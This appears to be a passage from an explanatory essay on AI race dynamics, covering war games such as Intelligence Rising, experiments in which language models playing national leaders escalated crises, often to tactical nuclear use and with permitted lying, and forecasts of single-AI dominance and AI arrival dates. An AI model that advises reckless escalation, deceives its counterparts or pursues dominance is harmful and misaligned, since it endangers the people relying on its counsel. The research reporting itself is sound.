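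A longer record comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to advanced AI. A 2024 paper by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues draws on the experience of people who had run 43 games over four years. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Cybersecurity mattered a lot, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. Since the paper relies on the organisers' observations, it is better evidence of common patterns than of how often they occur.

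War games can show that players fail to notice a threat, or that an alliance falls apart over who gets the chips, but not whether an AI could disable every rival data centre, because the organiser has to decide that before or during play. If the rules let the leading AI break into any network, it will probably win. Players also know that nobody will die and that the game will soon be over, which makes them much more willing to take a desperate gamble.

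### Language models as national leaders

Researchers can easily repeat a war game many times when language models are the players. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran repeated games with five models, using a single model in each game to play all eight fictional countries. They found that every model escalated conflicts to some degree. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to a summary of their results in *AI Arms and Influence*, by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and responded little to differences between opponents.

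In Payne's own experiment, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, and could lie. Occasionally the program replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew it was an accident.

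At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. After a nuclear-level move, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war was rarer. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser choice to the top of the scale, and Gemini chose it deliberately once.

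The effect of deadlines is most relevant to a race for AI monopoly. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. Its median peak escalation was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline, on a scale where 450 means using tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 means all-out war. If its six wins had fallen at random among the 12 games, the chance that none would be open-ended is about 3 per cent. However, the two groups of games used different crises, so the deadline may not fully explain the difference.

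A government that expected a rival to gain permanent control within a few months would also face a deadline. GPT-5.2's opponents expected its earlier restraint to continue, and some lost the game because of this. A leader in AI could likewise wrongly assume that a rival that had so far only complained would do nothing more.

The rules encouraged some of this aggression. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough gain won the game. Fighting wore down both armies, but civilian deaths carried no separate penalty. Some of the instructions also included the phrase "this opportunity may not come again". Payne found models reasoning about closing windows of opportunity in every game about a shift in power, but the models may have been repeating their instructions.

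Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently. The experiment is also weak evidence of what a superintelligence would do, since a model playing a president in a text game has no chips to protect and no plans of its own. It is better evidence of the advice a frightened government might get from its AI. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to nuclear proliferation and arms control, which resemble stopping a rival's AI programme more than a border crisis does.

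### Forecasts of one AI or several

There doesn't seem to be a good forecast of whether one AI will dominate or several will share power. Most of the available estimates are individual judgements, such as Kokotajlo's 2019 estimate of 30 per cent or more, which he based on an argument he later withdrew.

In 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published a survey that asked 75 researchers in AI safety and governance which kind of scenario would be the cause if AI led to an existential catastrophe. One option was a single hostile AI that quickly became able to dominate the world. The researchers disagreed widely about which scenarios were most likely. The question covered only futures with a catastrophe, so the answers leave out cases such as a government using AI to build a lasting but survivable monopoly.

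The question is hard to word precisely. In the three-company scenario, one system controls AI development, while three AIs and their human allies divide the benefits. Forecasters would count this as a monopoly if they asked whether anyone could build a rival without permission, but not if they asked who owned the results. They also have no past cases from which to calculate a rate.

### Forecasts of timing

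Forecasters have done much more work on when advanced AI will arrive, and their predicted dates have changed quickly. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario. They later raised this to about 75 per cent. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved their forecasts only slightly earlier.

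The next change was much bigger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Before this update, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50 per cent chance of it arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. The update draws on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. The forecasters calculated that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*.

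Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the news was urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors. Much of the change depends on METR's estimate for one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic alone had sped up, its lead would grow fast. But OpenAI matched Anthropic's best public model within about a week in November, so Anthropic is probably not the only company accelerating.

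An early date would also make a negotiated outcome harder. Inspections work in the three-company scenario only because people had developed the technology beforehand, as its author notes. Scher and colleagues cited an estimate in 2025 that on-chip monitoring that could resist a state might not be ready until 2030. If superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027, governments that want to stop each other's projects by agreement may have to rely on human inspectors, cut cables and switched-off data centres.
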